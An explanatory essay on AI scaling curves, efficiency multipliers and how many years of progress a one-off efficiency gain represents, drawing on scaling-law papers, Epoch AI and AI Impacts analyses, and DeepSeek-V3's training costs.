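# Whether Fixed-Factor Efficiency Gains Cause Sudden Jumps in AI Progress When Returns to Scale Are Logarithmic

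## Scaling curves, efficiency gains and the meaning of a discontinuity

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system, is the usual measure of a training run's size. Systems trained with more compute tend to perform better, and on many measures the returns look logarithmic, meaning that multiplying compute by a given factor adds about the same amount of capability each time. For example, each order of magnitude (a tenfold increase) adds about as much capability as the one before.

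Researchers also keep finding ways to train models with less compute. Suppose a laboratory finds a method that reaches any given level of performance with a tenth of the compute. If performance rises logarithmically with compute, the method has the same effect as using ten times more compute, and improves performance by about as much as earlier tenfold increases did. Whether such a gain can still cause a sudden jump in AI progress depends on how it changes the curve and what counts as a jump.

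### A curve shifted to the left

The curve for language models goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The paper estimates training compute as about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads in training. It measures performance by the loss, where lower is better. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 on that token, and at one in ten the loss is about 2.3.

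A scaling law is a fitted formula that links loss, or some measure of capability, to the compute, data or parameters that went into training. A common form is

L(C) = E + (K/C)^α

where C is training compute and K is a constant. E is the irreducible loss, the part of the error that no amount of scaling removes on a given kind of data, and the remainder is the reducible loss. The scaling exponent α sets how fast the reducible loss falls: each tenfold of compute multiplies it by 10^(−α). The compute formula of Kaplan and colleagues has no E in it, although they note that the loss must level off somewhere above zero.

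Few people care about loss for its own sake. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives an example based on coding tasks instead. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. The three models lie on a straight line when the share of tasks solved is plotted against training budget on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width. The figures are made up, and the pattern can hold only over a middle range because a percentage must stay between 0 and 100. The example also assumes that a falling loss produces equal steps of capability, without explaining how.

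Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for any result. In Amodei's example, solving 40% of the tasks now costs $5 million and solving 60% costs $50 million. Every point on the line moves left by the same distance. The factor of two is the method's efficiency multiplier, which Amodei calls a compute multiplier and many papers call a compute-equivalent gain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses efficiency in the same sense, counting one model as more efficient than another if it needs less compute to reach the same performance.

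*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes better methods by the compute they save rather than the performance they achieve, because performance scores come in many units and gains on them are hard to compare. For example, going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points. The amounts of compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance can be compared as a simple ratio. Such ratios sound large, though, and a reader may take "ten times more efficient" to mean that a system is ten times better, which the ratio doesn't imply.

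A little algebra turns the saving back into capability. Write the line as P = a + b·log₁₀(C), where P is capability and b is the gain from each tenfold of compute. A method with multiplier m makes each unit of compute do the work of m units, so the new line is

P = a + b·log₁₀(mC) = a + b·log₁₀(C) + b·log₁₀(m).

The last term does not contain C, so the gain in capability is the same at every budget. The gain grows only with the logarithm of the multiplier. With Amodei's numbers, b is 20 points, so a twofold multiplier adds about 6 points and a tenfold multiplier adds 20.

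The product mC is the effective compute, meaning physical training compute multiplied by the accumulated efficiency multiplier. Anson Ho, in a February 2026 newsletter for the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the same picture of a line moving left, but adds that it is too simple if the old and new lines are not parallel. Hernandez and Brown had earlier interpreted effective compute by comparing the compute needed to train today's models with the compute that would be needed to scale up older models, using more parameters and data but no better ideas, until they matched today's. That comparison yields a single number only if efficiency gains are the same at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explicitly makes this a condition for efficiency and compute to enter capability as a product.

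The term "effective compute" has a second use in the literature. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses it for the amount of research labour that a stock of chips can supply by running finished AI models, measured in equivalents of human researchers. Here, the term always refers to training.

### Step, slope and pace

So far the new method has produced a step, moving the whole line once by the same distance everywhere. People who say a discovery "accelerated AI" may mean a step, a change of slope (each tenfold increase in compute now yields a larger gain than it used to), or a change of pace (developers now move along the line faster). The table below extends Amodei's numbers to a step and a change of slope.

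| Training budget | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Step: ten times cheaper at every scale | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Change of slope: 30 points per tenfold, not 20 | 20% | 50% | 80% |

The last two rows of the table differ in whether the efficiency gain depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the efficiency multiplier as a function of compute, f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f is constant, the gain is scale-independent and the line shifts by a fixed step. If f rises or falls with C, the gain is scale-dependent. In the bottom row, f rises. At $1 million the new method saves nothing. It reaches 50% for $10 million, where the original method would need about $32 million, a multiplier of roughly 3.2.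 It reaches 80% for $100 million, where the original would need $1 billion, a multiplier of 10.

A laboratory that tested both new methods only at $100 million could not tell them apart, because both solve 80% of the tasks at a tenth of the original cost. At $1 million, one is still ten times more efficient than the original method, while the other is no better. Above $100 million, the method with the steeper line would pull ahead if the test had room for higher scores. A claim that a method is ten times more efficient is therefore incomplete unless it gives the scale at which it holds. It also leaves open whether the next tenfold increase in compute will add the usual 20 points or 30, which matters more for forecasting AI progress.

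A change of pace has no row in the table, because it leaves the curve alone. It concerns how quickly developers travel from one column to the next. Suppose that training budgets grow by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year and that better methods add another 0.2 (both numbers are invented). Effective compute then grows by half an order of magnitude a year, and at 20 points per order of magnitude capability rises by 10 points a year. In general,

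yearly progress = b × (yearly growth of compute + yearly growth of efficiency),

with both growth rates in orders of magnitude. A one-off step leaves everything on the right-hand side as it was. Capability jumps by b·log₁₀(m), and then carries on at the old 10 points a year from a higher starting point.

The formula also shows why slope and pace are easy to confuse. Raising b from 20 points to 30 increases progress from 10 points a year to 15. So does keeping b at 20 and increasing the growth of effective compute to 0.75 orders of magnitude a year. The two cases look identical on a graph of capability against time, so separating them requires plotting capability against compute. They also differ if budgets stop growing, because a steeper curve is of no further use to a developer who cannot move along it, whereas faster efficiency gains continue to help at a fixed budget.

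A step could still cause a change of pace. Amodei thinks that efficiency gains typically lead companies to spend more on training, because a smarter system is so valuable that they put the savings into larger runs. He also describes developers beginning to scale something new, such as when they added a stage of trial-and-error training for reasoning to models that had learned mainly from text. Early on, the new stage is so inexpensive that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brings large gains, and a company can quickly increase spending tenfold several times before the cost becomes a burden. Progress is fast because the early part of the curve is inexpensive, and it does not require any single discovery with a huge multiplier. In both cases the extra speed comes from decisions about spending, which need separate evidence because they do not follow from the shape of the curve.

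### Discontinuities in years of progress

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies by the research group AI Impacts, defines a discontinuity, or sudden jump, as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted. Its size is the number of years by which the progress came early. The calculation divides the gain since the last data point by the past yearly rate, then subtracts the years that passed. If a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now stands at 800, the 200 new units equal 100 years of progress at the past rate. They took five years to arrive, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

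AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it represents at least ten years of progress and large if it represents at least a hundred. It calls one robust if a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from a well-established trend and is not just noise around a ragged one. Large, robust jumps do occur in the historical record, though most of the trends the group examined have none. Because the measure subtracts elapsed time, a century without progress followed by the century's expected progress all at once counts as a discontinuity of zero (AI Impacts, 2019). The group also excludes measures that begin at zero, such as the number of scooters, because it is uninformative to count the first scooter as infinitely many years of progress.

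Measuring discontinuities in years of progress puts ships, explosives and AI models on a common scale, but the result depends on which past trend the researcher chooses. AI Impacts reassesses the trend at each data point. A trend that looked linear may come to look exponential, and several years of surprisingly fast progress may persuade a researcher that a new growth rate has begun. AI Impacts puts the steamship *Great Eastern* about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, using Royal Navy warships as a proxy for ships in general. The ship is only 11 or 13 years ahead if the trend is hyperbolic, meaning that it accelerates towards infinity at a finite date.

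The choice of measure matters just as much. Nuclear weapons were an immense jump in the energy released per unit of weight, yet AI Impacts found no clear sign that they made explosives more cost-effective. The size of an efficiency gain in AI also depends on the measure. At the invented growth rates above, a tenfold gain equals five years of past progress if we measure the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, which improves by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. The same gain equals only two years if we measure the capability of the best system, because that trend also includes growing budgets and totals half an order of magnitude a year. People who disagree about whether a discovery was a breakthrough may be using different measures.

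Mathematicians use the word differently. A function is discontinuous at a point if its value there differs from the limit of the values around it, or if there is no such limit, however small the gap is. By that definition, a graph of the best AI performance to date is discontinuous at every improvement, because it stays flat until a better model comes out and then jumps. Very few of those improvements need to be ahead of trend. Conversely, AI Impacts would count a smooth curve as having a discontinuity if it rose sharply between two data points.

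Progress can be fast without being discontinuous. If a quantity has long doubled every month, extrapolation would predict the next doubling. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) applies this to the possibility that AI systems might speed up their own improvement. Such a feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, but a quick enough loop would feel much like one to the people living through it.

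A lasting increase in the pace of progress can fall short of the ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. Suppose progress rises from 10 points a year to 15, with one data point a year. The first new point represents a year and a half of progress at the old rate but arrives after one year, which makes a discontinuity of only six months. Later points score no higher, and before long a researcher would accept the faster rate as the new trend. A tenfold efficiency gain raises capability by 20 points at once and then leaves the pace unchanged. The faster pace would make up those 20 points in four years and move further ahead each year after that.

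## Why capability is said to grow with the logarithm of compute

A tenfold efficiency gain adds a fixed amount of capability only if capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, treats this as a general fact about AI in *Three Observations* (2025), where he writes that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Those resources include data as well as training and inference compute. Altman does not say how he measures intelligence. This matters because the graphs that people cite for the claim have different things on the vertical axis and do not all have the same shape.

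### A power law that resembles a logarithm

The oldest evidence is the scaling law for loss, L = E + (K/C)^α, which is a power law. It resembles a logarithm when the exponent α is small. Let R be the reducible loss and R₀ its value at some starting level of compute. After x tenfold increases in compute,

R = R₀ · 10^(−αx) = R₀ · e^(−2.303αx),

where 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10. When y is small, e^(−y) is close to 1 − y. So as long as αx stays small,

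R ≈ R₀ · (1 − 2.303αx).

This is a straight line in x, the number of tenfold increases in compute, so it is linear in the logarithm of compute. Over a limited range, each tenfold increase therefore reduces loss by about the same amount.

In the 2020 fit by Kaplan and colleagues, the exponent for compute was about 0.05. A tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. Halving the loss takes twenty doublings of compute, a factor of about a million. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord finds the same relationship on the published graph, where the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises a millionfold. Because the Kaplan fit has no term E for irreducible loss, it treats the whole loss as reducible. A fit with a positive E would generally have a larger exponent, because the same fall would be a larger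 share of the reducible loss.

A power law looks less like a logarithm over a wide range of compute. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss, so the absolute reductions shrink. Starting from a loss of 6, the first tenfold increase removes 0.65, the third 0.52 and the sixth 0.37. A logarithm would subtract 0.65 each time and reach a loss of zero after a little over nine tenfold increases, which no model can do on ordinary text because the next word is often uncertain. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the trends in the 2020 study span six orders of magnitude, which is wide enough for the difference to show. Ord adds that the loss curve in a well-known 2022 study, usually called Chinchilla, flattens even faster than a power law. A positive irreducible loss would produce that pattern.

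### Benchmark scores

Many people who say that returns are logarithmic are thinking of test scores. The best-known example is from September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* plots o1's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, in two charts, one against the compute used in training and the other against the compute used while answering. In both, compute is on a logarithmic axis and the points rise along a roughly straight line.

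A line plotting benchmark accuracy against the logarithm of compute has to bend before it reaches 100%, and it usually has a flat stretch at the bottom too. Epoch AI compared training compute with accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions. Below about 10^24 operations, most models did no better than guessing. Above that level, accuracy rose by around 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, scatter widely around this trend. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33%, while DeepSeek-Coder-V2, released a year later, scored 43% with roughly a sixteenth of the estimated compute. A line through models of different ages therefore mixes the effect of compute with the effect of better methods. If developers increase compute and improve their methods at the same time, the line overstates the effect of compute.

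A much larger comparison supports an S-shaped curve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers about 7,000 models or model versions from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks. It defines the attainable score for a given amount of compute as the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. On each benchmark, an S-curve in the logarithm of compute described the attainable score about as well as a more flexible curve did. The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight, so returns will look logarithmic to a researcher who sees only that part.

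Zhang and colleagues also fitted their curves to earlier models and checked them against later ones. The curves still fit well on four of the six benchmarks, but on difficult mathematics problems later models kept scoring above the curve at the same level of compute. By one of their measures, knowing a model's compute helped only modestly. The S-curve's average calibration error on later models was 2.2%, compared with 3.6% for a flat line that ignored compute.

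The developers of the language model InfiX-V1 start from a different formula. *InfiX-V1* (2026) assumes that the share of wrong answers falls as a power of compute, so that each tenfold removes a fixed fraction of the remaining errors. This is closer to the S-curve than it looks. If the S-curve is logistic (the standard symmetrical form), the share of wrong answers is

1 / (1 + (C/C₅₀)^β),

where C₅₀ is the compute at which a model gets half the answers right and β sets the steepness. When C is far above C₅₀ this is almost exactly (C₅₀/C)^β, a power law. The two formulas agree near the top of a benchmark and disagree near the bottom. Neither is a logarithm, though either can pass for one over an order of magnitude or two.

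### Ability estimated from many benchmarks

One way around the floor and ceiling of a single benchmark is to combine many of them. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each test together. In its usual form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D))),

where A is the test-taker's ability, D is the difficulty of the test and s sets how sharply the test separates strong from weak. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Easy benchmarks separate weak models from each other and hard benchmarks separate strong ones, and models that took both connect the two ends of the scale.

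*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The ability estimates used no information about compute or release dates, yet they rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. This is better evidence than a straight line on one benchmark, because the estimates cover a much wider range of models. Epoch AI uses the same approach for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), its single scale of general capability.

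Better methods tend to arrive alongside more compute, which makes their effects hard to separate. To isolate the effect of compute, Ho and colleagues compared models within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since the models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. On average, a tenfold increase in compute added about 0.39 units of ability, while GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart. The estimates for the three families ranged from about 0.28 to 0.46 units. Each family had only four models, which is enough for a rough slope but a weak test of whether the relation is a straight line. Ho and colleagues expected a straight line within each family and did not have enough data to check whether efficiency gains vary with scale.

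Other summary measures behave similarly. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, and Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons. Both were close to linear in the logarithm of compute and in release date, with more than 91% of the variation explained. But leading models have used more compute nearly every year, so it is hard to tell whether these measures track compute or time.

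A little algebra shows what a logarithm means on such a scale. If ability is A = A₀ + k·ln(C), then the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are

e^(s(A − D)) = constant · C^(sk).

The odds of a correct answer rise as a power of compute. With the average slope found by Ho and colleagues, and a benchmark with s = 1, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by about 1.5. A model that scored 50% would score about 60% after one such increase and about 68% after two. The logarithm appears because item response theory measures ability by the logarithm of the odds, so equal steps of ability multiply the odds by equal factors. A scale that used the odds themselves would show a power law.

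### Predictable but poor scaling

All of these graphs have compute on a logarithmic axis, and Ord thinks this makes them look better than they should. Turn the straight line P = a + b·log₁₀(C) around and it becomes

C = c₀ · 10^(P/b),

where c₀ is a constant. Equal gains in capability require exponentially more compute. In computer science, exponential cost for linear gains is usually a sign that a problem is intractable, or at least that the chosen approach is. It is what one would expect from a program that simply tries every possible solution in turn.

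Ord considers the scaling law for loss little better. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. With an exponent of 0.05, the compute required then grows as the twentieth power of accuracy, whereas computer scientists rarely see powers above three in practical algorithms. He also notes that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each new model was visibly better, but in most areas of life people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources. In his view, the scaling laws are remarkably smooth and long-lasting, and they establish "poor but predictable scaling".

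Ord argues that better algorithms do not change this conclusion. A method with efficiency multiplier m turns the formula into C = (c₀/m) · 10^(P/b), which has a smaller constant but the same exponential. Ord cites estimates that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of about three each year, but says computer scientists would not be impressed by an exponential-time algorithm whose constant kept falling.

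That comparison works for a single improvement, but less well for a steady series of them. If the constant falls by a factor of three every year, it also changes exponentially, which offsets the exponential growth in the compute required. A developer with a fixed budget would gain b·log₁₀(3) each year, nearly half the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. In Ord's own figures, physical compute grows fourfold a year and effective compute grows twelvefold, with better algorithms supplying about 40% of the growth.

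The charge of intractability also needs qualifying. Computer scientists study how the resources needed to solve a problem grow as it becomes arbitrarily large, while an AI company may only need to reach a certain level of capability. Ord accepts much of this. He thinks the early advocates of scaling saw that training runs thousands of times larger were affordable and could still be worth the money. Progress can be impressive per year without being impressive per unit of compute. He also allows that someone may find a learning architecture with much better returns.

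### Compute in IQ points

Expressing a tenfold increase in compute in human terms makes it easier to judge how poor the returns are. A rough estimate that circulated online in 2026 puts it at about 50 IQ points, with a stated range of 25 to 100. On human intelligence tests, the chance of answering a typical question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. AI systems make the same rise on a typical benchmark over about one order of magnitude of effective compute. The estimate treats these two intervals as equivalent. At that rate, going from an IQ of 100 to an IQ of 1,000 would take eighteen tenfold increases in compute.

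This argument has several gaps. It compares a single question on a human test with a whole benchmark, which takes longer to go from 10% to 90% because its questions vary in difficulty. The figure for AI is also inferred from how long benchmarks last, which tends to be about a year, and assumes that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. The GPQA trend before 2025 was far shallower, at 12 points per tenfold increase in physical compute. At that rate, a 60-point gain would take five tenfold increases.

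Critics of the estimate objected that the curves result from how benchmarks are designed. Nobody publishes a benchmark that existing models have already solved, and designers make new ones hard enough to last for a while. Scores on any fixed test must also rise more slowly as they approach the maximum. The graphs might therefore look much the same however fast AI was improving. The reply was that benchmark curves are roughly symmetrical and similar in width when compute is on a logarithmic axis, whereas on an ordinary axis the later curves would be far wider than the earlier ones. This is a good reason to put the logarithm of compute on the horizontal axis. But a claim about IQ points also requires knowing how far apart two benchmarks should be on the vertical axis, and the reply does not establish that.

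*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a considerably lower estimate of about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability within a profession for each tenfold increase in effective compute, along with three times as many copies of the system and 1.25 times the speed. IQ tests usually set one standard deviation at 15 points, so 1.2 would be 18 points if the spread within a profession were the same as in the general population. Part of the evidence is that GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by about one standard deviation on exams designed for people, with perhaps 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute. The gap ranged from 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT to 1.4 on the verbal section of the GRE, and Redwood says its estimate has "huge error bars".

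Redwood Research also considers measuring ability by rank, with each tenfold increase in effective compute improving a system's rank among professionals by a factor of 20. This differs from measuring ability in standard deviations, because each further standard deviation above the median improves rank by a larger factor. In a profession of two million people, moving from the median to one standard deviation above it improves someone's rank from 1,000,000 to about 300,000, a factor of roughly three. Moving from three standard deviations to four improves it from 2,700 to 63, a factor of more than forty.

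### The choice of scale

Likewise, a monotone rescaling of any capability measure keeps systems in the same order but changes the distances between them. The table below applies three measures to the 2020 scaling law for loss, starting from a loss of 6.

| Measure of progress | Gain from the 1st tenfold | Gain from the 3rd | Gain from the 6th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the loss | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
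| Number of times the loss has halved | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Rise in 1/loss, relative to a starting value of 1 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The models and their predictions are the same for all three measures. But each further tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller gain on the first measure, an equal gain on the second and a larger gain on the third, so only the second grows exactly with the logarithm of compute.

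A practical example is the time horizon, which the AI evaluation organisation METR defines as the time a human needs for software tasks that an AI system completes half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares time horizon with training compute within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Whitfill and colleagues found roughly a power law over about four orders of magnitude of compute, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the time horizon by about the same factor. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared. The curve levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and they do not regard two families as decisive. They also inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores, so those results are partly a rescaling of benchmark data.

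The logarithmic ability scale and the power law for time horizon are compatible. Ho and colleagues found that ability tracks the logarithm of time horizon fairly closely, with 85% of the variation explained. Their two fitted slopes together imply that a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 units of ability and multiplies the time horizon by about four. Two such increases in a row would raise ability by equal steps, but they would lengthen a 10-minute horizon to about 42 minutes and then to nearly three hours, so progress measured in minutes would accelerate.

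Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear "in theory", meaning that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. It warns that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. When the index was launched, for instance, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. The spacing between ECI scores also depends on assuming that benchmark scores follow a logistic curve. A different S-shaped curve could fit similar data but space the models differently.

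An efficiency multiplier is a ratio of two amounts of compute, so changing the scale used to measure capability doesn't change it. The scale does affect the size of the capability gain. A tenfold multiplier adds 0.39 units on the ability scale whenever it arrives, but it adds more minutes of time horizon the later it arrives.

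## What a one-off efficiency gain adds, in capability and in years

The amount of capability an efficiency gain adds depends on the scale used to measure capability, but the number of years of progress it adds mostly does not. Years are therefore the better unit for judging whether a gain would count as a sudden jump.

### From a multiplier to years

If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds b to capability, a method with multiplier m adds b·log₁₀(m) at any budget. Ordinary progress also comes from growth in effective compute. If that grows by a factor G each year, a normal year adds b·log₁₀(G). Dividing the gain by a normal year's progress gives

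years of progress = b·log₁₀(m) / (b·log₁₀(G)) = log(m) / log(G).

The slope b cancels when a gain is converted into years of progress, so the result doesn't depend on how much capability a tenfold increase in compute adds. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a tenfold efficiency gain adds 0.39 units on the ability scale of Ho and colleagues, where a normal year adds 0.42. In Amodei's coding example, the same gain adds 20 points and a normal year adds 21.6. In both cases, the gain equals 0.93 years of normal progress.

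The formula for years holds even if returns aren't logarithmic. A model that uses the new method has the same effective compute as one that ordinary growth would have produced log(m)/log(G) years later, so the two perform equally well on any curve that rises with effective compute. If returns are logarithmic, the gain in capability is also the same size whenever the method is introduced. Both results assume that m is the same at every scale, which isn't true of some methods.

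A researcher can still get a different answer by extrapolating the wrong trend. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by four, and effective compute grows twelvefold a year. If the best model can now do 10-minute tasks, the best model a year ago could do tasks of a little over 2 minutes. A one-off tenfold gain raises the horizon from 10 minutes to 40. A researcher who expected the horizon to keep growing by about 8 minutes a year, as it did last year, would count this as nearly four years of progress. Expecting exponential growth to continue gives 0.93 years.

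### The same gain against fast and slow trends

Ord's Forethought essay uses fourfold yearly growth in compute and a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, which makes G in the formula 12. Epoch AI's more recent *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That makes G about 15 if software still improves threefold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is that software improves tenfold a year, which would raise G to 50.

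The fivefold figure is an average since 2020, and recent growth may have been much slower. Ho wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is still that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, but developers disclose so little that there may have been larger ones. If training compute stopped growing and software kept improving threefold a year, G would be 3.

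Chip supply suggests a value in between. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* notes that the leading companies' compute can grow faster than the world's supply only while they can still increase their share of it. Once their growth slows to 2.5-fold a year, threefold software progress would make G 7.5.

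The table below is an original calculation from the formula. It gives the size of a one-off gain in years, assuming the gain comes on top of the yearly growth in each row.

| Yearly growth of effective compute (G) | 2× gain | 10× gain | 100× gain | 1,000× gain | Gain needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (a slow trend, for comparison) | 1.0 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10 | about 1,000× |
| 3 (compute flat, software 3×) | 0.63 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 | about 59,000× |
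| 7.5 (compute 2.5×, software 3×) | 0.34 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.4 | about 560 million× |
| 12 (compute 4×, software 3×) | 0.28 | 0.93 | 1.9 | 2.8 | about 62 billion× |
| 15 (compute 5×, software 3×) | 0.26 | 0.85 | 1.7 | 2.6 | about 580 billion× |
| 50 (compute 5×, software 10×) | 0.18 | 0.59 | 1.2 | 1.8 | about 10^17× |

At any of the recent average growth rates (the bottom three rows), a tenfold gain equals less than a year of progress. Even a thousandfold gain falls far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. At G = 12, a single discovery would have to match a decade of rapid budget growth and steady improvement in methods to reach that threshold.

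The same gain is a larger discontinuity when the background trend is slow. A thousandfold gain equals 2.8 years of progress at G = 12 but ten years at G = 2. The model improves by the same amount in both cases, but at G = 2 the field would have needed longer to get there without the discovery. If chip production or money begins to limit training runs, later discoveries will therefore look more dramatic on a graph of progress over time, even if they are no better than earlier ones.

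Uncertainty about G has a limited effect on how many years a gain is worth, because that number depends only on the logarithm of G. Ho's 80% range for yearly software progress runs from twofold to fiftyfold. Combined with fivefold yearly growth in compute, this puts G between 10 and 250. A tenfold gain is then worth 1 year of progress at the low end of G and about 0.4 years at the high end.

### Why most gains do not stand out

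Amodei writes that every leading AI company regularly finds many compute multipliers. Most are about 1.2, some are about 2, and occasionally one is about 10. At G = 12, these are worth roughly four weeks, three months and eleven months.

Most of these gains are already part of the trend. Six multipliers of 1.2 combine to almost exactly 3, a full year of software progress in Ord's figures. Models plausibly improve this way, through many small gains. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 separate innovations in the pre-training (the main stage of training, mostly on text) of just two models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A forecast that extrapolates past progress and then adds next year's multipliers of 1.2 and 2 counts those gains twice.

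Only the part of a gain that exceeds the usual improvement puts the field ahead of trend. If efficiency normally improves by a factor of g each year and improves by a factor of m in one year, the jump is log(m/g)/log(G). If a tenfold discovery is the only improvement in a year when efficiency would normally have tripled, the surplus is a factor of 3.3, and the jump shrinks from 0.93 years to 0.48. A twofold discovery as that year's only improvement would leave the field two months behind trend. The figures in the table therefore apply only if researchers also make all their usual improvements. They may not if the discovery replaces methods they would otherwise have refined.

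Gradual adoption further smooths the jump from a one-off efficiency gain. Ho notes in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that even a company that immediately knew how to copy a rival's innovation would need a new training run, which might take three months. Working out the method usually takes longer. A small academic team needed seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Several companies released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

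The company that makes a discovery may also introduce it slowly. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explains in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that developers want experiments to confirm a method before they commit to a long and costly run. Suppose a tenfold gain enters the best models in equal proportional steps over two years, with a new model every quarter. At G = 12, each model is only about six weeks ahead of what a forecaster would have expected from the previous one. After two years the field is 0.93 years ahead of its old path, but no single model stands out. A company that puts the whole gain into its next large model would produce a visible step, even if its rivals were slow to follow.

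### Savings and larger models

A laboratory with a tenfold efficiency gain can train a better model for the same money, or the same model for a tenth of the money. Only the better model advances frontier capability, and Amodei expects companies to choose it for as long as their finances allow.

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, a newsletter from early 2025, gives two reasons to expect this. A better method raises the performance that a very large training run would achieve, which makes the run more attractive. It also makes AI services cheaper, and if those services can replace other inputs such as human labour, customers will spend more on them in total. Investment in AI computing rose by more than three orders of magnitude while algorithms were improving rapidly, so efficiency gains did not stop companies from spending more, though this doesn't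 establish how much of the rise they caused.

According to the same newsletter, US spending on computers grew to about 1% of GDP by 2000, then fell as a share of the economy even though computing kept getting cheaper. The newsletter's explanation is that the market became saturated. Spending on AI could follow the same path if systems stop finding valuable new uses, in which case efficiency gains would mostly reduce costs.

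Individual models do not always follow Amodei's pattern either. According to a September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it used a smaller model and focused on the later stages of training.

G already includes the usual growth in budgets, so a larger budget adds to the jump only if the discovery leads a developer to spend more than it otherwise would have. If a tenfold gain also leads the developer to double its planned budget, effective compute rises twentyfold and the jump at G = 12 grows from 0.93 years to 1.2.

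### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 language model in December 2024. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. R1 attracted enormous attention, and the share price of the chip designer Nvidia fell by about 17%. Many people concluded that DeepSeek had changed the economics of AI. Amodei argued that V3 was the more important innovation, and that even V3 was roughly in line with the existing trend.

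DeepSeek published enough detail for outsiders to check its costs. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* applies the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^24 operations. The run took around 2.7 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek's own cost figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, according to a company statement quoted in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*.

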